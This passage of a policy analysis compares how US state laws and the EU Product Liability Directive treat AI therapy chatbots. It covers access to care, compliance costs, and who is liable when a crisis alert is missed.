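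The trials also support caution, because nearly all the favourable results came from software used with staff involvement. A legislature that wants patients to get what the trials tested has reason to require that involvement.

Opponents of bans on AI therapy point to patients who have no therapist. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be denying residents a safe and effective treatment. The evidence for most products doesn't support calling them "safe and effective", but the worry about access is reasonable, since unguided iCBT reduces depression more than being on a waiting list does.

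Strict rules may also remove the more careful products first. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that when people in Illinois tried to use Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash, the company showed them a message asking them to complain to their legislators. Slingshot argued that the law had shut out apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots free to do harm. The company has an interest in saying so, but general chatbots did stay available to the same people. The cost of compliance can have a similar effect without a ban. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

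These cases do not show what former users of these apps did next, which is the important question. Some may have found a therapist, while others may have turned to ChatGPT or gone without. Researchers could compare crisis calls, hospital visits and chatbot use across state borders, because the state laws differ so much and arrived so close together. For now, the strongest objection is to rules like the Illinois ban on detecting mental states, which could remove a safeguard for patients who do have a therapist. A state can require a clinician to be answerable for treatment without such a ban, as Rhode Island does.

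### Who is liable when an alert is missed?

A patient might send an AI guide an alarming message at night and harm herself before anyone contacts her, either because the safety classifier missed the message or because it flagged it for a therapist who was asleep. None of the state laws described here sets a time limit for answering an alert or directly specifies who must compensate the patient.

In Illinois, a therapist who uses AI appears to be exposed to liability, because the law makes professionals fully responsible for the AI's outputs. Orrick describes the same rule in Maine. The Illinois provision governs when a professional may use AI, and the act's penalties are fines, so it does not by itself settle a patient's claim for damages, though the patient's lawyer would surely cite it.

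Rhode Island divides responsibility more sensibly. The therapist is responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, "but not for vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". The software company would therefore probably be responsible if the classifier missed a message, and the therapist if they ignored an alert. It is harder to assign responsibility for an alert that arrived while the therapist was asleep, because a court would have to decide whether reasonable oversight includes checking alerts at night.

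The Colorado General Assembly's act has a similar-looking but narrower clause. Its consumer-protection section does not make therapists liable for a developer's defects and leaves the developer's liability to existing consumer law. The section does not protect therapists from ordinary malpractice claims for failing to respond.

Utah offers companies a defence if they write, follow and document a suitable safety policy. But the statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, limits the defence to actions under the state's rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct. A company could use it against a charge of practising therapy without a licence, but it might not help against a family's claim for negligence.

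In some states, the new laws let patients sue the company. Vermont gave private parties the remedies of the state's Consumer Protection Act against companies that offer unlawful AI services. California's 2026 law lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation sue, or a parent sue on the child's behalf. Adults elsewhere would mostly depend on ordinary negligence and product-liability law, under which they usually have to prove that the failure caused the harm. The parties in *Raine v. OpenAI* disagree about causation.

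The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. A patient harmed by a defective classifier could therefore claim against its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The patient would still have to show that the classifier was defective, and a missed case would not necessarily show this if the classifier was known to miss one case in ten.

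Liability could also discourage monitoring, because a service that screens every message creates a record of the warnings it failed to act on, which could be used against it in court. Crisis-protocol laws reduce this incentive by requiring some response, but a company can comply by sending a helpline message without having anyone read the alerts.
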